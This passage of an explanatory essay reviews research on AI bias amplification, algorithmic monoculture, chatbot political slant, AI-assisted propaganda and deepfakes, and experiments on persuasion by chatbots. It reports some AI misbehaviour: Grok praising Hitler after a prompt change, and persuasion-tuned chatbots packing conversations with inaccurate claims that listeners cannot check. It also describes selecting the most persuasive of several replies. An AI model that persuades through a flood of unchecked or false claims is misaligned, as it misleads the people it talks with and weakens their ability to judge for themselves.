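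This is a strong objection to the claim that such models inevitably make prejudice worse, although users who type short prompts still get few female mechanics. It also suggests that rewriting the captions to describe men and women in the same way could help.

Other research suggests that some of the amplification is real. *Deeper Diffusion Models Amplify Bias* (2025) found that a small image model roughly matched the proportions of women and men in its training data, while deeper models exaggerated the imbalance. *Stay Fair! Ensuring Group Fairness in Diffusion Models Across Guidance Scales* (2026) examined guidance, a step that makes a picture fit its prompt more closely by exaggerating the difference between what the model would generate with and without the prompt. In Stable Diffusion 3, guidance increased the share of the real-world majority gender in 75% of the cases where that majority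 was male and 71% where it was female. Guidance can therefore skew the output of a model that would otherwise produce roughly the right proportions.

Few developers publish their training data, so most audits compare models' output with the workforce instead. In the United States, 48% of scientists are women, but *Newer Is Not Fairer* (2026) found that women made up only 1% to 18% of the scientists that image generators drew. Of the programmers they drew, 97% to 100% were men. These results are much further from the actual workforce than Kay and colleagues' results for Google Images, although the two studies covered different occupations.

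Image models differ considerably in how they portray the gender balance of jobs. *Automated Evaluation of Gender Bias Across 13 Large Multimodal Models* (2025) found that Gen-4 exaggerated the gender imbalance in US jobs by about 44%. At that rate, a job that is 70% male would come out about 79% male. Nova Canvas and Titan G1 V2 reduced the imbalance. *A Large Scale Analysis of Gender Biases in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2025) found that Flux models more often exaggerated the share of women in majority-female jobs, while Stable Diffusion models more often reduced it. These differences suggest that developers' choices matter and that exaggeration isn't an unavoidable result of learning from the web.

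Text models show a similar pattern. *Generating the Modal Worker* (2025) examined workers that language models invented for 41 occupations. The models included too few women in male-dominated jobs and too many in female-dominated ones. In an occupation with about 36% women, the typical figure in the sample, the models' share of women was 6 percentage points too low. Kay and colleagues had found the same kind of exaggeration in image search ten years earlier.

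### People who pick up a model's bias

A model's bias might also change its users, who then produce more biased material for the next model. Glickman and Sharot tested the first half of this loop in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (2024). In one experiment, people looked briefly at 12 faces and judged whether the faces were on average more happy or more sad. They answered "sad" about 53% of the time, a slight bias. An AI system trained on their answers did so 65% of the time. New participants, who began with no clear bias, gave an answer, saw the system's answer and could then change their own. Over the session, their initial answers shifted from about 50% "sad" to about 56%.

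There was no comparable shift when people saw another person's answers instead of the system's. This was partly because the system's bias was stronger, and partly because people gave its answers more weight when they believed a machine had produced them. An accurate system, however, made people more accurate.

That experiment used a small image classifier, but Glickman and Sharot also tested Stable Diffusion, which drew white men in about 85% of its pictures of financial managers. When participants were asked which person in a set of faces was most likely to be a financial manager, they chose a white man about 32% of the time before seeing such pictures and about 38% afterward.

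This is good evidence that people learn bias from a model, but it doesn't by itself make the harm new. Kay and colleagues changed people's estimates with ordinary search results, and Guilbeault and colleagues did so with Google Images. The advertisements Sweeney studied may have been part of a full loop, in which searchers' clicks influenced what Google showed the next searchers. The newer element is a system that exaggerates a bias before returning it to people who trust the system more than they trust each other. Nobody seems to have shown that this effect continues over months of ordinary use, and chatbot users also hear from colleagues, newspapers and friends who may correct the bias.

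### The same mistake everywhere

In an algorithmic monoculture, many organisations rely on the same system, or on systems that make the same errors. Suppose that ten employers each wrongly reject 10% of qualified applicants. If they make their mistakes independently, the chance that all ten will reject a particular qualified applicant is 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion. If they all use the same model, and it gives an applicant the same verdict every time, the chance is 10%. Each employer's error rate is the same in both cases, so an audit of any one of them would not reveal the difference.

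Kleinberg and Raghavan showed in *Algorithmic monoculture and social welfare* (2021) that a shared algorithm can make hiring worse overall even when it is more accurate than each firm's own method. One reason is that a second firm judging independently would have caught some good candidates the first firm missed.

Using models from different companies helps less than one might expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Larger and more accurate models made especially similar errors, even when they came from different companies. Randomness in a model's answers can give an applicant another chance, but this helps little if the model consistently marks her down.

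Monocultures existed before language models. Lenders have used the same few credit scores for decades, and a business that Google ranks low has few other ways to be found. Language models extend the problem to decisions that recruiters, landlords and teachers used to make separately. Their prejudices differed, so an applicant whom one recruiter disliked could try another. A shared model removes that protection, so it does more than repeat an old harm on a larger scale. How often this happens depends on how many employers let a model reject people without human review, and there is little public data on that.

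Similar models can also make writing more uniform. In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content* (Doshi and Hauser, 2024), some writers received story ideas from GPT-4. Readers rated their stories more highly, but the stories were more alike than those by writers who had no help. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang et al., 2025) found that models from different companies often gave strikingly similar answers to open-ended questions. When asked for a metaphor about time, most of them wrote that time is a river. Publishers who imitated whatever ranked well on Google had also made the web more uniform, but they still had to write their own pages.

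### Political slant

Political slant is harder to establish than an error about age, because there is no census of political balance to check against. American conservatives have accused social networks of bias for at least a decade. In 2016, former Facebook contractors told Gizmodo that their colleagues had kept conservative stories out of the site's list of trending topics. Facebook denied any systematic bias and later replaced the human editors with software.

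The best measurement from that period, Huszár and colleagues' *Algorithmic amplification of politics on Twitter* (2022), found a slant in the other direction. It compared how far politicians' posts travelled among users with the ranked feed and among a random group whom the company had kept on a chronological feed. In six of the seven countries studied, ranking boosted the mainstream right more than the mainstream left. In Canada, for example, it increased the reach of Conservative politicians' posts by 167% and that of Liberals' by 43%. The researchers could not explain the difference. Complaints about deleted posts or suspended accounts are a separate matter, and this result doesn't refute them.

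The dispute spread to generated images in February 2024, when users asked Google's Gemini for German soldiers from 1943 and it drew some of them as Black or Asian. Its pictures of America's founders were similarly improbable. Google stopped Gemini from generating pictures of people for several months. The company said it had tuned the system to show a range of people but had not accounted for requests where a range was clearly wrong.

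The tuning was a response to the kind of skew described above. In 2015, Kay and colleagues had set out three choices for image search: accept exaggerated stereotypes, match the real workforce, or show men and women equally. Any of these can be defended for a request like "a scientist", but a request for a particular army in a particular year has a right answer. A search engine making this mistake would still have shown photographs somebody had taken, whereas Gemini generated images of people who had never existed.

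The results of audits of chatbots' political opinions depend heavily on the method. *The political preferences of LLMs* (Rozado, 2024) gave 24 conversational models 11 political questionnaires, and most results were left of centre. But *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger et al., 2024) found that models often answered differently when they could write freely instead of choosing from a list. Few users ask a chatbot to fill in a questionnaire, so free answers are a better guide to what users see.

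In *Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models Through User Evaluations*, Westwood, Grimmer and Hall (2025) therefore asked about 10,000 Americans to rate 24 models' open-ended answers to 30 political questions. On most of the questions, both Republicans and Democrats thought that nearly all the models leaned left. People saw less slant when the researchers told the models to be neutral. This is fairly strong evidence of how people perceive chatbots, but it doesn't settle whether the chatbots are wrong, because an accurate answer can seem to favour the party that agrees with it. Persuasion experiments are needed to test whether a slant changes anyone's vote.

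In November 2025 Anthropic published a test of political bias that doesn't require defining the political centre. The company gave models pairs of requests from opposite sides, such as requests for essays defending a Democratic policy and a Republican one, and checked whether the two answers were equally helpful. The dialect experiments used paired tweets in a similar way. Gemini 2.5 Pro was even-handed in 97% of pairs, Grok 4 in 96%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 94%, GPT-5 in 89% and Llama 4 in 66%. Anthropic makes Claude and used a Claude model as the grader, so the small differences at the top mean little. Equal treatment is also a poor standard when the evidence clearly favours one side.

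A developer can change a chatbot's slant quickly, and users may not be able to tell why its answers have changed. In July 2025, xAI instructed its chatbot Grok not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims if they were well substantiated. Within days Grok was praising Hitler on X, and xAI removed the instruction.

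## Propaganda and fake accounts

People outside the AI companies can also use a language model to write propaganda, which they then post under false names. Governments and political consultants ran fake accounts long before ChatGPT, paying staff to write the posts and using simple programs to repeat them. Generating the text saves them work, but it may not win them many more readers or converts.

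### The steps of a campaign

Someone who wants to spread a falsehood on social media has to write it, run accounts that can post it, get people to see it and persuade some of them. Take the rival firm in Harwick, which has 500 generated posts about the rusted bolts where its owner might once have written ten. The number of people he persuades is roughly

posts × views per post × chance that a view persuades someone.

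Suppose someone publishes ten posts about a local footbridge, each post gets 200 views, and one view in 1,000 persuades somebody. He persuades two people. With 500 posts and the same rates, he persuades 100. But residents will spend only so much time reading about a footbridge. If the 500 posts get only 2,000 views in total, each gets four on average, and he still persuades two people.

Language models make propaganda almost free to write. They also make fake accounts cheaper to run, because they can invent a persona, post regularly about ordinary things and reply to strangers in their own language. The owner still has to register the accounts and get past the platform's checks. Language models help less with finding an audience, which depends on followers, the platform's recommendation algorithm or paid advertising.

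### Russian accounts in 2016

The Internet Research Agency, a Russian organisation closely linked to the government, ran the best-known campaign of the social media era. Its staff posed as Americans online before the 2016 presidential election. According to *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*, a team of 400 published almost 1,000 items a week across 470 pages, accounts and groups at the campaign's height. The posts may have reached 126 million people on Facebook.

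That figure counts anyone who could have seen a single post. *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter* (Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues, 2023) instead tracked 1,496 individual American Twitter users, surveying them several times during 2016 and collecting the posts that could have appeared in their feeds. About 15 people, or 1% of the sample, accounted for 70% of the exposure to Russian accounts, and 10% accounted for 98%. In the last month of the campaign, the average feed contained about four Russian posts a day, compared with 35 from politicians and 106 from national news media. Strong Republicans had about nine times as many Russian posts in their feeds as Democrats or independents did, so the campaign mostly reached people who already favoured Donald Trump.

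Eady and colleagues then compared each person's opinions before the campaign with their opinions just before the election, and with their vote. They found no meaningful link between exposure and changes in either. They estimated that exposure went with a fall of 0.18 percentage points in the Trump vote, with a 90% interval from a fall of 1.15 points to a rise of 0.78. About 21% of American adults used Twitter, so even a rise of 0.78 points among users would be about 0.16 points across all adults. That is less than the 0.77 points by which Trump won Wisconsin, a state Hillary Clinton needed.

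This is fairly strong evidence that the Twitter posts did not decide the election, but it doesn't come from an experiment, and the estimates depend heavily on a few people with very high exposure. It also leaves out Facebook and the hacking of Democratic emails. The campaign may have done some of its damage indirectly, since years of argument about Russian interference gave Americans a reason to distrust their elections.

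Cambridge Analytica, a British political consultancy, became a symbol of the same election. It obtained data on up to 87 million Facebook users through a personality quiz, worked for Trump's campaign and boasted that it could target voters by their psychology. The breach of privacy was real, but nobody has shown that the targeting changed many votes. Britain's data regulator concluded in 2020 that the firm had mostly used standard methods and widely available technology. Simon and Altay (*Don't Panic Yet*, 2025) think the stories about the firm probably explain why so many people fear AI-written messages tailored to each voter. They cite an experiment in which GPT-4's tailored political messages were no more persuasive overall than its untailored ones.

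### A propaganda site that switched to AI

Most research on AI propaganda takes place in laboratories, but one Russian operation provided something close to a natural experiment. The website DC Weekly posed as an American news outlet and used invented journalists. Until September 2023 its operators copied articles almost word for word, mostly from the Russian broadcaster RT and the American far-right site The Gateway Pundit. On September 20 they began using OpenAI's GPT-3 to rewrite articles, many of them from Fox News or Russian state media. The date is known because they carelessly published some of the model's notes, including one describing the article as favouring Trump and portraying Democrats negatively.

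*Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) examined 22,889 of the site's articles. After the switch, the site covered a wider range of topics and published 2.4 times as many articles a day as it had in the busier period beforehand. The researchers then showed 880 Americans articles about the war in Ukraine, ten from before the switch and ten from after it. Both sets made readers more likely to agree with the article's main claim, by about the same amount, and readers found the website equally credible either way.

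The site therefore published more articles, with no change in how persuasive they were. Wack and colleagues did not measure how many people read the extra articles. They also can't rule out other changes at the site as a cause of the increase, and lower writing costs don't readily explain it, because copying and pasting was already nearly free. The model's main contribution may have been to add slant. The operators could now have it rewrite ordinary news reports in a hostile tone, so they no longer depended on a few partisan sources. They also used it to score articles for importance, presumably to help choose which to publish.

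Most of these generated articles seem to have been there to make the site look like a real newspaper. The operators' purpose was to plant a smaller number of invented stories. One of them, that Ukraine's President Zelensky had bought luxury yachts, spread widely because tens of thousands of people, including members of the US Congress, repeated it on social media.

### Election deepfakes

*We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (2024), by the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan for the Knight First Amendment Institute, tests many commentators' prediction that deepfakes would mislead voters on a large scale in the 2024 elections. It covers every case in a database that *WIRED* compiled from elections around the world. In 39 of the 78 cases, nobody intended to deceive. For example, a Californian candidate who had lost his voice to laryngitis openly used a cloned voice to speak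 to voters.

Kapoor and Narayanan estimated that making something similar without AI, by hiring an actor or a video editor, would have cost no more than a few hundred dollars in each of the other 39 cases. They also cite a News Literacy Project count of false claims about the 2024 US election, in which "cheap fakes", such as slowed-down or misleadingly cut videos, were seven times as common as AI-generated content.

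The most famous American case was a January 2024 robocall that used a copy of President Biden's voice to tell people not to vote in the New Hampshire primary. The man who made the recording said it took him 20 minutes and cost $1, according to PolitiFact's *Not the AI election*. A human impersonator could have recorded the same message, and the existing rules on robocalls applied. The Federal Communications Commission fined the consultant behind the call $6 million.

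The cost comparison is convincing for a single fake, but less so for large numbers. If a human-made version costs $300, 1,000 different versions cost $300,000, which a foreign government can afford but an angry resident of Harwick cannot. The database also contains only cases that people noticed, and Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that it may have many gaps. Another list for the same elections had 133 entries.

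### Whether attention is the limit

Simon and Altay, with the cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier, had argued in *Misinformation reloaded* (2023) that fears about AI and misinformation were overblown. In their later essay, they argue that a false article has no effect unless somebody sees it, and that people have little attention to spare. Those who want false stories about a politician they hate can already find plenty, so producing more doesn't increase demand. Most other people rely on a few news sources they trust, and a model can't easily give an unknown website the reputation of the BBC.

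People who see propaganda rarely change their minds. Simon and Altay describe an experiment in which 1.7 million persuadable American voters each saw an average of 754 political advertisements over eight months, with minimal effect. In another, researchers removed political advertisements from people's Facebook and Instagram feeds for six weeks before the 2020 election and found no effect on turnout or opinions of the candidates. If well-funded campaigns barely influence voters, cheap fake accounts are unlikely to do much better.

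This evidence comes mostly from national elections, where voters constantly hear about the candidates. Simon and Altay accept that generated content could matter more in a data void, but they see no reason why it would do better there than other content. A council election in Harwick is closer to a data void than a presidential race. If the *Courier* publishes two articles about the candidates, 500 posts could easily be most of what residents read about them.

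Critics also point out that the platforms' defences, like the *Courier*'s letters editor, have limited capacity. Frances Haugen, who leaked internal documents from Facebook, says in Xinhua's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026) that propagandists can keep changing a post slightly until some versions get past the moderators. Motyl and Gurley, in *Don’t Let Generative AI Distract Us from the Real Election Risks*, agree with Simon and Altay that AI mainly helps people cause old kinds of harm and that distribution matters most. But they are more worried, because social media companies laid off many of the employees who used to limit that distribution.

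Propaganda can also do harm without changing anyone's vote. Once people know that realistic fakes exist, a politician can dismiss a genuine recording as AI-generated. Researchers call this the liar's dividend. In August 2024, Trump falsely claimed that AI had been used to enlarge the crowds at Kamala Harris's rallies. Kapoor and Narayanan, who are otherwise sceptical, count the liar's dividend among AI's real dangers.

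A separate work, also called *Generative Propaganda* (2025), disputes the sceptics' explanation but not their conclusion. It finds that influencers and political consultants often make their use of AI obvious, or use it to promote their own side, because a deceptive fake could damage their reputations or get them into legal trouble. On this account, social pressure limits deepfakes more than cost or distribution does. That pressure restrains people with reputations to protect more than it restrains anonymous accounts, which have little to lose.

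### Swarms of AI personas

In January 2026 the journal *Science* published a warning by 22 researchers that AI could remove some of the limits on earlier campaigns. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, define a malicious swarm as a group of AI-controlled accounts that

- keep lasting identities and memories,
- pursue a shared goal while varying what they write,
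- adapt to people's reactions as they happen,
- need little human supervision, and
- can work across several platforms.

They accept Eady and colleagues' finding that the Russian posts had no detectable effect on opinions, but they think this was partly because a campaign run by people is expensive and slow. A swarm could test thousands of versions of a message and keep the ones that worked. It would also be harder to catch. Older campaigns often posted identical text from many accounts, and platforms look for accounts that behave too much alike. That method would work much less well on accounts that each write in their own style and post at their own times.

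The researchers think the main danger is what UBC's *AI swarms could hijack democracy* (2026) calls "synthetic consensus", the illusion that everyone agrees. People reasonably treat agreement as evidence, but it is good evidence only if those who agree made up their minds independently. Suppose ten residents of Harwick post that the council knew about the rusted bolts, and each is right 60% of the time. For a reader who starts at even odds, ten independent opinions raise the odds that the claim is true to (0.6/0.4)¹⁰, or about 58 to 1. If one person who is right 60% of the time controls all ten accounts, the odds are only 1.5 to 1.

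Businesses and governments have long faked grassroots support. Platforms and readers could often spot it because a convincing crowd needed many writers. If a swarm of AI-run accounts could create such a crowd quickly and with little human work, it would do more than amplify an old harm, because it would defeat a defence that relied on the work being slow.

A swarm would still need real people to see its posts. Its accounts could like and repost one another's posts to distort the recommender's rankings, but by election day in 2016, 75–80% of the exposure that Eady and colleagues measured came from reposts, mainly by ordinary users. Without such reposts, a swarm's audience would be mostly its own accounts.

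Schroeder and colleagues present these harms as conditional and say that platform design and regulation will affect how serious they become. They describe no real campaign with all five features. The individual abilities are better established. Models can write convincing posts, hold a conversation and remember earlier ones, and they have changed people's minds in one-to-one experiments. Nobody has yet shown that a swarm can combine these abilities to shift opinion in a real community.

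The proposed defences also have drawbacks. Platforms could require accounts to prove that a human runs them, for example, but millions of people lack identity documents, and dissidents may need to stay anonymous. Schroeder and colleagues therefore suggest accounts that are verified but anonymous to other users, along with constant monitoring for coordinated behaviour. They expect attackers to adapt, and hope mainly to make large campaigns more expensive.

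### Campaigns that OpenAI has caught

AI companies can see some of this activity directly because propagandists use their products. OpenAI rates the campaigns it finds on the Breakout Scale, from Category 1, where posts stay on one platform and never spread beyond the campaign's own accounts, to Category 6, where a campaign prompts a policy change or a call for violence.

Many propaganda campaigns that use AI have done badly. A Russian operation posted 50 YouTube videos with an AI newsreader, which had about 255,000 views in total, but its main account on X had only 172 followers. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports no sign that anyone had reshared the videos or that the media had cited them. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes campaigns of Chinese origin about American tariffs and data centres. It says that the data centre campaign tried to exploit existing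 worries about energy prices but had no meaningful reach beyond its own activity. CyberScoop points out that OpenAI wants to build data centres and so is not a neutral party.

Two campaigns got further. OpenAI disclosed them in October 2026 in *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*. In one, Russian operatives ran a fake research centre in Latin America, mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation. OpenAI put it in Category 5, the highest level of any operation it had disrupted, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). Yet the operatives used ChatGPT mostly to write reports to their superior. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that much of the centre's published work was original research by local employees who apparently did not know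 they were working for Russians.

In the other campaign, Iranian operatives used ChatGPT to invent seven journalists and write their articles. According to *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026), they placed almost 100 fabricated stories in small and medium-sized news outlets. This partly answers Simon and Altay, because the operatives used generated text to reach readers who already trusted the outlets. The campaign closely resembles a network that the Daily Beast exposed in 2020, before ChatGPT, in which at least 19 invented commentators had placed more than 90 opinion articles in 46 publications.

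None of these campaigns looks much like a swarm. CyberScoop reports that even a Chinese operation that combined thousands of fake accounts with AI models employed hundreds of people. But OpenAI can describe only the campaigns it catches on its own services. A careful operator could run a downloadable model on private computers, and a swarm that passed for a crowd of local residents might never be reported.

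### The 2026 midterms

Campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated advertisements in the American midterms of November 2026, up from about $50,000 in the 2024 cycle, and Republican-affiliated groups were behind 90% of the 2026 advertisements, according to Deck (2026), in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*. Some of the advertisements showed events that never happened, such as Abdul El-Sayed, a Democratic candidate for the Senate, laughing at cards that read "Death to America".

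By October the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, had counted 220 AI-generated advertisements worth more than $137 million, or about $620,000 each, Xinhua reports. Since a fake of this kind costs at most a few hundred dollars to make by older methods, nearly all the money must have gone to getting people to see it. This fits the view that reaching an audience is the expensive part, but that expense does little to stop a domestic campaign with plenty of money from spreading propaganda.

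The advertisements do not seem to have helped much. *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (Javaid, 2026) reports that Republicans suffered heavy losses, and that the Democrat James Talarico won a Senate seat in Texas although he was among the most deepfaked candidates. But election results are weak evidence of the advertisements' effect, because Republicans might have lost by more without them, and campaigns may aim their harshest attacks at opponents who are already doing well. A better test would show an AI-generated advertisement in some randomly chosen areas and a conventional one in others, then compare the votes.

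## Persuasion in conversation with a machine

A chatbot can ask a resident of Harwick why she still trusts the council and then answer the reason she gives, whereas a fake account posts the same accusation to all its followers. Canvassers and salespeople have always worked the way the chatbot does, but search engines and social networks could only choose which of other people's words to show. According to *Synthetic gatekeeping in health chatbots*, conversational systems add a further layer of influence because they adapt their explanations to what they know about the user. How much this matters depends on whether chatbots change more minds than feeds or advertisements do.

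### Facebook's experiments on voting and emotion

On November 2, 2010, the day of the US congressional elections, Facebook showed about 60 million adult users a message at the top of their feeds encouraging them to vote. It included a button to announce that they had voted and the faces of up to six friends who had already pressed it. Another 611,000 users got the message without the faces, and 613,000 got no message. Bond, Fariss and colleagues checked public voting records for 6.3 million users in *A 61-million-person experiment in social influence and political mobilization* (2012).

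Those who saw their friends' faces were 0.39 percentage points more likely to vote than those who got no message. The message without faces had no measurable effect on voting. Bond and colleagues estimated that the experiment produced about 340,000 extra votes, most of them from close friends of people who had received the message. Jones, Bond and colleagues repeated the experiment in the 2012 presidential election and again found a significant increase in voting (*Social influence and political mobilization*, 2017).

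For a week in January 2012, Facebook also hid some emotional posts from the feeds of 689,003 users. Kramer, Guillory and Hancock (2014) found that when Facebook hid positive posts, the share of positive words in people's own posts was 0.1 percentage points lower, a difference of one word in every 1,000. The average participant wrote under 200 words that week, so at that rate it would take more than a month for the difference to add up to one word.

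The study caused an outcry because nobody had asked these users to take part. Facebook had treated their acceptance of its data policy when they joined as consent. Verma, the journal's editor, wrote in *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction* that the company's practices might not have been fully consistent with the principles of informed consent.

In both experiments, friends supplied the words or faces, and Facebook chose who saw them. The effect on each person was tiny and mattered mainly because Facebook could reach so many people.

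### Arguments tailored to one person

Experiments with chatbots use far fewer people and find much larger effects. In one of the best known, 900 people debated for about ten minutes with either another person or GPT-4. According to *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (2024), an early version of the study, the researchers randomly assigned each participant a topic and a side. In some debates, the opponent received personal details about the participant, such as age, gender and political affiliation.

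When GPT-4 had these details, the odds that a participant ended up agreeing more with the opponent were 81.2% higher than in an ordinary debate between two people, according to *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025). Odds of 1.812 to 1 correspond to a probability of

1.812 / (1 + 1.812) ≈ 64.4%,

so GPT-4 was the more persuasive debater in about 64 of every 100 comparisons that did not end in a tie. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% interval from 26% to 161% for the increase in odds.

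The study's evidence that chatbots persuade by tailoring their arguments is weaker than it first appeared, though people often cite the result as proof. In September 2026, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) reported in *Author Correction* that they had made a calculation error, and that the difference between GPT-4 with and without personal details was not statistically significant after all. A much larger set of experiments suggests that tailoring helps, but only slightly.

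### What makes a chatbot persuasive

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults talk to one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. They rated their agreement with a statement on a scale from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. The persuasive effect is the difference between their final ratings and those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

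Some participants instead read a 200-word message written by a model. Hackenburg and colleagues found that a message by GPT-4o moved opinions by 6.1 points and one by GPT-4.5 by 6.9 points. Conversations with the same models moved opinions by 2.9 and 3.6 points more than the messages did. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found that neither interaction nor tailoring was clearly more persuasive than a generic message on controversial American issues. Hackenburg and colleagues' British experiments were much larger, so they are better evidence that conversation is more persuasive than a written message, though people may be harder to persuade on subjects they already argue about.

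The table shows how much various changes added to the persuasive effect in the British experiments.

| Change | Extra shift in opinion |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o as of March 2025 instead of August 2024 | 3.50 points |
| Software that picks the most persuasive of several replies, in open-weight models | 2.32 points |
| An instruction to argue with facts and evidence, instead of just to be persuasive | 2.29 points |
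| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.59 points |
| Software that picks the most persuasive of several replies, in commercial models | 0.63 points |
| Personal information about the participant | 0.43 points |

The researchers trained a second model on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how much each reply would shift a person's opinion. At every turn, the chatbot wrote at least 12 replies, and the software sent the one with the highest predicted effect. With this addition, the persuasive effect of a Llama model small enough to run on a laptop rose from about 6 points to about 9, matching the older GPT-4o. A propagandist could therefore get a fairly persuasive chatbot without using a commercial service that might ban them.

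The models persuaded people mostly by making many factual claims, and the claims became less accurate as the models became more persuasive. Overall, 81% of the claims were accurate. When the researchers told the newer GPT-4o to argue with facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. With the most persuasive combination of changes, a chatbot made about 22 claims per conversation, and 30% of them were inaccurate. That is six or seven inaccurate claims in a few minutes, compared with about one in an average conversation.

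The false claims do not seem to have caused the extra persuasion. When Hackenburg and colleagues told a model to invent information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. David Rand, one of the researchers, told Science News in *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth." More likely, a model that has to produce dozens of facts runs out of good ones.

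A month later, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained.

### Voters in three countries

People often hold policy opinions loosely, so their preference between candidates might be harder to change. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, tested this before the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. They randomly assigned about 6,000 people to talk with a chatbot that argued for one of the two leading candidates.

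In the United States, the chatbot supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and the one supporting Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. In Canada and Poland, voters who opposed the chatbot's candidate moved about 10 points. Even the American shift towards Harris was several times larger than the typical effect of a television advertisement in earlier research. The smaller American effects fit the idea that firm loyalties limit persuasion, as Argyle suggests in the commentary *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence*.

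The researchers had told the models to be truthful, but those arguing for right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims in all three countries. The participants knew that the chatbot would try to persuade them, which could have made them more sceptical than usual or more willing to pay attention. Nature Asia therefore cautions that it is unclear whether the effects would occur in a real campaign.

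### Newer models against human experts

Many of these models were a year or more out of date by the end of 2026. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven newer ones on 19,145 people and recorded support for a policy as yes or no, which makes the effect easier to picture. In their first experiment, a conversation with a chatbot added about 20 supporters per 100 participants for a proposal to let illegal immigrants pay the lower university fees that states charge their residents. A campaign video of up to a minute added 13 or 14. The chatbots argued in text for several minutes, so they had more time than the videos and could also respond to participants.

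Claude models were consistently the most persuasive and Grok 4 the least. Telling the models to use facts made Claude and Grok more persuasive but roughly halved GPT-5's effect, from about 20 extra supporters per 100 people to 11. Chen and colleagues also found that opinions shifted more in conversations where the chatbot suggested concrete actions, and less in those where it directly rebutted the user. But chatbots may rebut more when people resist, so this doesn't show which tactic works.

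Humans can argue back too, and the most demanding comparison is between AI and people who argue for a living or in competitions. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with members of the public, the best performers from a persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win up to £1,000.

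The AI moved opinions by 8.2 points more than the ordinary people, 5.9 more than the canvassers, 5.6 more than the tournament's best performers and 4.6 more than the debaters. Among participants who had opposed a policy beforehand, 48% of those who talked with the AI supported it afterwards, compared with 24% to 34% for the human groups. The researchers then gave 43 of the debaters another eight hours with a coaching tool, which let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place, but the AI still moved opinions by 4.1 points more than they did.

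The AI's main advantage was speed. Its replies averaged 294 words and began to arrive in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the AI had to write as briefly and slowly as a human, it only tied with the coached debaters, and the number of factual claims it made per conversation fell from about 37 to 12.

A listener can question most of the claims a canvasser makes, but she can hardly check 37 claims in a quarter of an hour. Participants in the experiment noticed few of the false ones, and their sense that the other side had lied had almost no correlation with how many of its claims were inaccurate. Arguing with people is very old, and a chatbot does it by a mechanism any canvasser would recognise. But the chatbot does more than make canvassing cheaper, because its speed weakens the listener's ability to check claims, which depended on people talking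 slowly.

Five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero.

### From opinions to actions

Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, asked people to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses, because people can change a survey answer without acting on it. The petitions covered subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. In two experiments with 14,779 British adults, talking with an AI for about seven minutes made people 12.8 and 19.7 percentage points more likely to sign than a conversation on a neutral subject.

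The versions of the chatbot that changed opinions most differed from those that produced the most petition signatures. Giving people information about the issue was effective at changing their opinions but was the least effective of eight strategies for getting signatures. Most of the effect on signing came from people who already agreed with the petition. The result was similar for Facebook's voting message in 2010, when information alone had no effect on turnout but showing friends' faces increased it.

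The AI's advantage can extend to real money. In a separate experiment with canvassers who had raised money for Save the Children, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity. The canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence. Four and a half months later, people who had talked with either were no more willing to give than anyone else. Signing a petition and giving away a bonus are also small acts, and nobody has shown a comparable effect on a decision as serious as changing jobs or refusing a vaccine.

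### Whether people listen outside an experiment

The studies paid people to spend several minutes discussing politics with a machine. Suppose a candidate in Harwick invites 10,000 voters to talk to a chatbot about the footbridge, and 200 of them (2%) accept. If 20 in every 100 adopt his view, as in Chen and colleagues' first experiment, he wins over 40 people. If only 15% of that effect remains on polling day several months later, he keeps six of them. He would do better to hold the conversations in the last week before the vote, although his opponent could also use a chatbot.

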